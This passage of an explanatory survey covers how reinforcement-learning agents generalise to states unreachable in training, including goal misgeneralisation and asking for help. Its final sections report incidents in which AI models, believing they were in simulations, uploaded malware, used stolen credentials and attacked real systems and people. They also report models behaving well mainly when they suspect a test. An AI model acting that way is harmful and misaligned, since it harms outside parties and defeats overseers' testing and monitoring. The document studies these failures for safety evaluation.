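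loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ [ e_r + ½γV e_p + m_r + ½γV m_p ]

The sum has one term for the best test policy and one for the learned policy, and V is the highest possible return. The errors e_r and e_p measure how much the abstraction misrepresents rewards and transition probabilities by grouping different histories together. The mismatches m_r and m_p measure how much the grouped training task differs from the grouped test task. All four are averages, weighted by how often that term's policy encounters each situation in the test.

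If γ is 0.9 and rewards are at most 1, the highest possible return, V, is 10. If the rewards also match perfectly and both transition terms are 0.01 under both policies, the bound is 10 × 2 × (0.45 × 10 × 0.02) = 1.8, so small mismatches can allow a loss of 18 percent of V.

A second result relates the loss to the number of abstract states N, the number of training steps T and the number of actions A. The loss is at most of the order of

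1/Nᴬ + (1 − u)ε + u + B, with u = (N − 1)/(T + N − 1)

Here u is the expected share of test time in abstract states that did not occur in training, ε is the error in those that did, and B accounts for differences between the two grouped tasks. With 1,000 training steps, u rises from about 1 percent for 11 abstract states to about 50 percent for 1,001. But the first term falls as N grows, because a finer grouping can represent the task more accurately, so an intermediate number of abstract states is best.

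This result relies on strong assumptions. It treats the mixes of abstract states in training and testing as random draws, with every possible mix equally likely, and assumes that the agent learns accurate rewards and transitions for the abstract states it visits. The term B does not shrink when N does, and the theory gives no method for finding a good abstraction. In the icy maze of Suau and colleagues, agents stopped using the colour signal, which in effect left them with fewer abstract states, and they went to the wrong goal as a result.

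Mustakim and Lehnert give an example in which even the ideal abstraction fails. An agent in a corridor sees only one sign, at the start, which points left or right towards the goal. If training includes both signs, an agent that remembers only the sign can find the goal from any distance. But if every training episode shows the "right" sign, the agent has no experience of the abstract state for "left", so the assumption that test situations fall into groups the agent already knows is false.

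### Known effects of a changed context

Sometimes a designer knows the equations behind an environment but can train in only one version, or context, of it. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) used such equations to produce approximate experience of other contexts.

The method builds on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The context-enhanced Bellman equation is the same equation for an approximate environment, in which rewards and transitions change along a straight line as the context moves away from the training context c₀. For deterministic transitions, the approximate next state in context c is

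s′ + D(c − c₀)

where s′ is the next state in the training context and D is the rate at which it changes with the context. The agent records ordinary moves, shifts each next state in this way for a randomly chosen nearby context, adjusts the reward, and trains on the altered move. The network receives the context as part of its input.

The boat from the discussion of linear control never encounters a current in training. A current of strength c pushes the boat c units further, so D is 1. The reward is minus the square of the distance off course, so a recorded move that ends 2 units off course gets −4. With a current of 0.5, the same move would end 2.5 units off course and get −6.25. The straight-line estimate of the reward is −6, an error of 0.25. With a current of 1, the estimate is −8 and the true reward is −9, an error of 1. Doubling the change in context makes the error four times as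 large.

Chapman and colleagues proved that errors in the action values also grow at most with the square of the distance from the training context, provided that transitions and rewards change smoothly. In a small gridworld where the agent sometimes slips, the measured errors followed this pattern. The proof requires a low enough discount rate, γ. If the next state changes linearly and no faster than the state, action or context, and the policy's action changes as fast as the state, γ has to be below 0.5, whereas the Four Rooms experiments used 0.99.

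The researchers compared the method with ordinary training and with training on real experience from nearby contexts. In a pendulum task with varying gravity and goal positions, the method consistently beat ordinary training, and in some contexts it also beat training on real nearby experience. In two harder tasks, it did about as well as training on real nearby experience in most contexts. But ordinary training was best when a simulated cheetah had to run much faster than in training, and real nearby experience gave better results for some of the directions in which a simulated ant had to walk.

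The assumption of smooth change is false for a box resting on a ramp. When friction is high enough to hold the box, a small change in friction has no effect, so D is zero. The method would then wrongly predict that the box stays still on ice.

### Relations between objects

Planning researchers describe a state as a list of facts about objects, such as "block a is on block b". In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) trained agents on such descriptions. Their network keeps a list of 64 numbers for each object and updates it over 30 rounds, using the lists of objects that appear in the same facts. It applies the same calculation to every object, so it can process a puzzle of any size. Because the available actions vary with the objects, the policy scores possible next states instead of actions.

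The test puzzles were larger than the training puzzles. In Blocks, where the agent stacks blocks into a tower, training puzzles had up to 7 blocks and test puzzles up to 17. In Miconic, where a lift picks up and delivers passengers, training buildings had up to 8 floors and test buildings up to 59. No move adds a block or a floor, so the agent can't reach the states of the larger puzzles from the smaller ones.

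The agents solved all or nearly all test puzzles in six of the ten kinds of puzzle without any special changes. They solved all of them when the training method considered every possible next state and the agent always chose the top-scoring one. Each agent also kept a list of visited states and avoided returning to them, so it could not get stuck in the loops that stopped Charniak's Q-learning agents.

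The table shows the four other kinds under the same conditions.

| Puzzle | Solved | Likely cause of failure | Result of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics (moving packages by truck and plane) | 36% | The network cannot express a necessary relation, and optimal plans are hard to compute | 100% with an extra fact and a different training objective |
| Grid (finding keys and opening doors) | 79% | The same two causes | Not tested |
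| Reward (collecting items in a maze) | 80% | Some items are too far away for 30 rounds of updates | Not tested |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 68% | Training included too few dead ends | 100% with exact values from a table |

The method assumes that the right choice depends on relations the network can express. This is false in Logistics, where the network cannot determine whether a vehicle carrying a package is in the package's destination city. As a result, it may treat two situations alike when they require different moves. Ståhlberg and colleagues fixed this by adding the missing fact to the description.

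Training for the shortest solution pushed the agents away from rules that would have generalised. A short general rule can solve every Logistics puzzle, but probably no such rule finds the shortest solution to each. The new training objective instead rewarded the agents for reaching the goal without going in circles.

### Rules learned from pairs of demonstrations

A designer may not know how behaviour should change with the goal. In *Bilinear Flow Policy*, Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) trained robots to learn this relationship from demonstrations. They used imitation learning, in which the robot copies an expert and receives no rewards, but it faces the same problem with new goals.

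Suppose the demonstrations cover goals between 0 and 40 centimetres along a table, and the new goal is at 60. The policy picks a demonstration as an anchor, say one with its goal at 40, and treats the new goal as this anchor plus a difference of 20. The demonstrations include the anchor and pairs of goals 20 centimetres apart, such as 10 and 30, but not this combination of anchor and difference.

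The network combines the anchor a and the difference δ in a restricted way:

prediction = f₁(δ)g₁(a) + f₂(δ)g₂(a) + … + f_r(δ)g_r(a)

If r is small, f and g can be learned from familiar differences and anchors, then used to predict the result for new combinations of them. The goal's position, for example, needs only two terms, because a + δ = 1 × a + δ × 1. The full method uses this formula within a process that turns random noise into a short series of actions, so the policy can represent several good ways of reaching a goal.

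In simulation, robots using this method reached unseen goals in 79 percent of trials on average, compared with 58 percent for an earlier method that also used anchors and 30 percent for a standard policy. On two tasks with a real robot, the success rates were 50, 39 and 18 percent, respectively. The method also did better in simulation than a policy with a hand-built geometric symmetry. Its success depended heavily on how the robot represented its camera images. With unseen goals, it succeeded 76 percent of the time using a pretrained vision network and 45 percent using one trained from scratch on the demonstrations.

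Jung and colleagues proved that the error for unseen goals is at most a problem-dependent constant times the training error. The proof assumes that a few terms are enough and that the demonstrations cover the necessary differences. In their tests, errors were larger when the difference was less like those in the demonstrations.

A change in the goal can be misleading even when the policy has seen a change of the same size in training. If a barrier crosses the table at 50 centimetres, moving the goal from 10 to 30 centimetres only makes the robot reach further, but moving it from 40 to 60 means the robot has to lift its arm over the barrier. The demonstrations never show the robot doing this, so the rule learned from them is wrong for the new goal.

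### Detecting a false assumption during training

A false assumption built into the network can lower the training return, because it restricts the policy in reachable states as well as unreachable ones. On the sloping floor, for example, a symmetric network cannot act correctly both to the left of a central goal and above it. Both cells are reachable, so the agent does badly in training if it has to start from each of them.

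Other false assumptions cannot be detected in the training contexts, however long training continues. The box on the ramp behaves as predicted in the training context, and an agent that has learned to go to the top left corner gets a perfect return as long as the goal stays there.

A developer can look for such mistakes by holding back some contexts from training. Weltevrede and colleagues chose their Four Rooms training settings based on performance in a separate set of unreachable contexts, then used other contexts for the final test. Held-back contexts provide information that the training contexts lack, but only about the kinds of change they include. For instance, testing on new doorway layouts cannot show what the agent would do if the doors were locked.

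## What unreachable states reveal about trust in a policy

Charniak noted that people can trust reinforcement learning in the wider world only if it works in novel cases, and that researchers increasingly test agents in unreachable states for this reason. Witty and colleagues imagined a self-driving car trained on typical road surfaces that has to use a newly paved road. If it drove erratically there, we would conclude that its policy was not general enough.

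Taken together, the two papers support this argument:

1. In use, an agent will meet states that its training environment could not produce.
2. Good performance in reachable states does not settle what the agent will do in those states.
3. An outside evaluator often cannot find out which reachable states the agent visited, so success in a reachable state may come from memory.
4. Unreachable states are therefore the only ones the evaluator can be certain are new to the agent, and a test of how it handles novelty should include them.

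### How far the premises hold

Witty and colleagues based the first premise on the huge number of states in real applications. With so many states, an agent will probably encounter some that it did not visit in training, but many of those may be reachable. It encounters unreachable states only if something outside its control differs from training, as the road surface does for the car. Such differences are common in open environments but may not occur in closed ones. For example, an agent that only plays the ordinary version of Amidar never encounters an unreachable state.

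We also learn little about how difficult a state is from knowing that an agent has never seen that exact state before. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice. Most of these new states differ from earlier ones only in trivial ways, so the premise that an agent will face new states is interesting only if we also specify how large the differences will be.

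The second premise follows because the training return does not depend on behaviour in unreachable states. Success in training therefore cannot guarantee success elsewhere, but it can still be evidence of it, as it was for the CoinRun agents that trained on 16,000 levels. A developer who uses the same network and level generator again has good reason to expect a similar result.

The third premise applies mainly to outsiders, such as someone evaluating a company's commercial agent. A developer can search its own records, although this can be a large job. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, reported looking for cases in which a model had reached the real internet during a test. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts,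 some of them from reinforcement learning, and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide-ranging access. An evaluator with complete training records could pick off-policy states that the agent never visited in training.

The conclusion also assumes that the evaluator knows everything the network trained on, including any pretraining data. Under a definition with a positive threshold, an agent may have visited a few states that count as unreachable.

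### Small samples and reused tests

An evaluator who edits a few states by hand examines a tiny part of the unreachable set, which limits what a good result can show. Suppose an agent passes 300 tests drawn at random from the situations it will face in use. Its failure rate in those situations is probably below 1 percent, because an agent that failed 1 percent of the time would pass all 300 tests only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Hand-picked states do not support such an estimate, because nobody knows how they relate to the situations the agent will face.

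This objection applies less to a bad result, because a single failure refutes the claim that an agent copes with small changes. Witty and colleagues changed ordinary features of the game, such as the player's position, rather than searching for the most damaging edits as an attacker would, and the agent still did badly. The failures are therefore unlikely to be freak cases, but the results don't show how often they would occur in use.

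Another objection is that a developer can train on any test state that someone has built. The state is then reachable, and the agent's success in it may come from memory. This is true because reachability depends on the training environment, and adding a starting state changes that environment. In a world as small as the 7 by 7 grid, a developer can add every goal to training and leave nothing to extrapolate to.

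In an open world, new situations keep arising, so the developer can repair each known failure without learning much about the next one. An evaluator who wants to measure extrapolation after such a repair needs test states that the developer has not seen. After its incidents, Anthropic added tests that reproduce them, including an exercise with no permitted solution. It acknowledged that its earlier tests had not anticipated these situations and that other gaps probably remain.

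### Recognising unfamiliar states and asking for help

A policy may be trustworthy without acting well in every unfamiliar state, as long as it detects that the state is unfamiliar and stops or asks for help. If a better driver could have continued safely, a car that pulls over on an unfamiliar surface does not extrapolate under Witty and colleagues' definition, but its owner may still have good reason to trust it.

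Plaut and colleagues proved that this approach can work in principle. Their agent learns while it acts, never gets a fresh start, and can make irreversible mistakes. Such an agent may have to choose between one action that leads to high reward forever and another that leads to low reward forever, and without help it cannot tell which is which. Plaut and colleagues therefore gave it a mentor, who shows which action they would take whenever the agent asks. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks when the current state is too different from those it has learned about.

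As the number of steps T grows, the agent's average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful, however. The bound on the total shortfall grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions of the state space. The bound on the average shortfall per step therefore shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), and halving it takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps. That is 16 times as many with one dimension and about 4.2 million times as many with ten.

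The proof also assumes that what the agent learns in one state applies to nearby states, and that the agent can measure which states are near. If a doorway in Four Rooms moves by one cell, an agent that measures distance in pixels might treat the new state as nearby and not ask for help, even if it now needs a different route.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested how well practical methods decide when to ask an expert for help. Each experiment paired a novice agent that had mastered its training tasks with an expert that could do the test tasks. The test tasks were harder or different, such as larger mazes, more difficult CoinRun levels or blocks in new colours. The novice had never worked with the expert. At every step, a coordination rule determined which of the two acted. The score was the reward minus a penalty for each step the expert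 took, combined across several penalty sizes.

The researchers compared 23 methods in 19 environments. They included three main approaches:

- Confidence methods call the expert when the novice's action scores do not clearly favour one action.
- A novelty detector, Deep SVDD, learns a compact region that contains the training inputs and calls the expert when an input falls outside it.
- A random method calls the expert with a fixed probability, whatever the state.

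No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. The confidence methods did significantly better than the novelty detector in 10 of them. The random method beat more sophisticated ones in several environments, although it uses no information about whether a state is unfamiliar. In 10 environments, a coordination rule trained directly on the test tasks with the expert did substantially better than the best ordinary method, so better decisions about when to ask the expert were possible.

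Setting the threshold for asking is also difficult without experience of the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues simulated the problem in the training environment by training a weaker agent on a few of the tasks and using the original novice as its expert. To decide how weak to make this agent, they had to know roughly how badly the novice would do in the real test. They considered this a minimal requirement, but a developer may not know it for situations that have yet to occur. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) studies how robots can adapt their requests to people during exploration tasks.

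Tests in unreachable states are still necessary despite these results. The decision to ask for help is also the output of a policy, and training leaves it as undetermined in those states as any other decision. An evaluator can test this decision there and count a timely request as a success. The Amidar agent's network represented the edited boards differently from familiar ones, so the agent might have had the information it needed to ask for help. But no detector can respond to a change that does not affect its input, and in some situations, such as midway through overtaking another car, there may be no time to ask and no safe way to stop.

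### Loss of competence and the wrong goal

Asking for help is a remedy for an agent that does not know what to do, but some agents fail in new states while acting confidently and skilfully. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but uses them for something other than the intended goal. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not assume that the network contains a plan.

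The best-known experiment in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" used CoinRun. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall. Reaching it earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The agents trained with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In the test levels, the coin was in a random accessible place. No action in the game moves a coin, so nearly all these test states were unreachable. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

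The number of coins collected does not show this clearly. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent because the coin often lies in the path of an agent that runs to the right. The small difference could be due to better avoidance of monsters and lava. When the researchers watched the agent, it did not seek out the coin and continued to the right past it.

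Langosco and colleagues also examined what the agent had learned instead. PPO trains a policy and a value estimate together. The value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. To see whether the policy was also directing the agent to the wall, they made the wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The policy and the value estimate had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. An evaluator who relied on the value estimate to detect failure would have seen high values at an end wall with no coin.

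The researchers proposed a formal test for telling the two kinds of failure apart. It calculates the probability of an observed path τ in two ways:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum is over possible goals R, and each term includes how likely the path would be if the agent were pursuing that goal. The second is over fixed rules d for reacting to inputs without pursuing a goal. The weights η are the prior probabilities of each goal and rule. If the reward is low but p_agent is higher than p_device, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

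In a 20 by 20 grid, a path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. The calculation requires a list of the goals an agent might have, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that it soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

Witty and colleagues' definition of extrapolation does not separate these failures, since both give a low return, but the difference matters for safety. Langosco and colleagues argued that an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent agent can only cause accidents. Accidents can be serious too, but a skilful agent gives less warning because its movements don't look confused.

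Whether a goal is wrong depends on what the designer wanted, and the training environment may not contain that information. In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The training rewards were consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether the agent failed depends on which of these the designer cared about.

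### Training against the wrong goal

More varied training can remove some of these ambiguities. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Most of the possible coin positions never occurred in training, so the agents extrapolated successfully. Mazes were harder, and agents trained with cheese placed in a region around one corner kept heading for the corner unless the region was quite large.

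These remedies rely on the designer knowing which feature to vary. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that finds the revealing levels itself. Their method uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return there. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels, whereas minimax regret training minimises the regret on the worst mix an adversary can choose.

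Suppose a mouse has to find cheese, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 percent of levels. A mouse that always goes to that corner loses at most 1 in each of the other levels, which lowers its average return by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may therefore produce this policy. If an adversary then chose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, the policy's regret could be as high as 1.

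Both halves of this comparison have general proofs. If the share of revealing levels is no greater than the training tolerance ε, ordinary training can end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal. If a policy can observe which level it is in and its worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return is within ε of the best possible on every mix of levels in the space.

In practice, the adversary is another program that has to find such levels and estimate the regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested several versions in three kinds of maze, with the share of revealing levels ranging from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The table shows the results.

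| Maze | Ordinary training | Minimax regret methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | Needed about 10% revealing levels | All versions succeeded with 1% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Needed about 1% | Succeeded with smaller shares |
| Keys and chests, where only chests earn a reward | Needed about 10% | Best version succeeded with every share tested; one version did worse than ordinary training |

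The best version could edit levels and used the exact maximum return in each, which a designer rarely knows. Without it, the program used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level. If the agent has never done well in that level, the estimated regret is low even though the true regret is high. Such errors misled the level-editing adversary in the maze with keys and chests.

When the original mix contained no revealing levels, an adversary that could only replay levels had none to find, but one whose edits could move the cheese out of the corner was able to create them and prevent the failure. The method mainly makes more states reachable, rather than teaching an agent to cope with unreachable ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stated that it assumes the developer can train on a revealing level once someone has identified it, and that the reward there is correct.

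### States that evaluators cannot stage

Some states fail the first of these conditions because nobody can produce them before the agent is in use. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has given the example of an input that is infeasible to compute in advance. Suppose a policy behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of a particular very large number. If nobody can calculate the factors, no evaluator can show them to the policy. But the policy can recognize them with a simple rule, by multiplying any two numbers in its input and checking whether the result matches.

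An evaluator can try a substitute input, such as the known factors of a different large number. This would expose a policy that reacts to the factors of any large number, but not one that reacts only to the factors of this number. Made-up factors would not work either, because their product would not equal the number. Knowing that the rule exists would help, but the evaluator would have to find it in the network rather than in the policy's behaviour.

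The states an evaluator cannot test are not the same as the unreachable ones. An evaluator can stage most of the unreachable states described so far with a small edit, such as a new goal in the grid. But if a language model writes its own text, a state in which it has written the correct factors is formally reachable, because some policy writes exactly those digits. No one can name that policy in advance, and random exploration has practically no chance of finding it, so an evaluator cannot test the state even though it is reachable.

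Future events raise a similar but less extreme difficulty. An evaluator can give a model a later date or an invented news report, but cannot know what details the real event will bring. The model may respond to a close enough imitation as it would to the real event, but it may respond differently if it can tell the two apart. A model can also mistake real details for invented ones. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, a model saw dates from 2026, assumed that the real year was 2025, and took the dates as a sign that its surroundings were simulated.

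### Simulations and real systems in 2026

In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, models acted on real systems after their prompts had described a simulation. In four cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had to find secret information on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. In another exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, so a model that is willing to stop also needs a way to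 do it.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation, then tested it by rerunning the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It also suggested that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulated.

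In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. It was right, so the result is hard to apply to real systems.

The incidents show that a test can miss behaviour that appears under slightly different conditions. Anthropic had never tested a model in an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. However, the incidents do not show that the models failed because the states were unreachable. Almost any new prompt is formally unreachable, and these models behave well on many of them. Anthropic also found milder forms of the same reasoning in training.

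Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) investigated a separate incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommended that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model has reasoned that nothing is real.

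Good behaviour in a test raises the opposite doubt, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. Anthropic's audits of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32–36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objected that the company had given little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. An evaluator would need to know both to predict what the model would do in the same situation if it believed the consequences were real. Monitoring a model in use could catch some of what tests miss, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible appear to be weakening.
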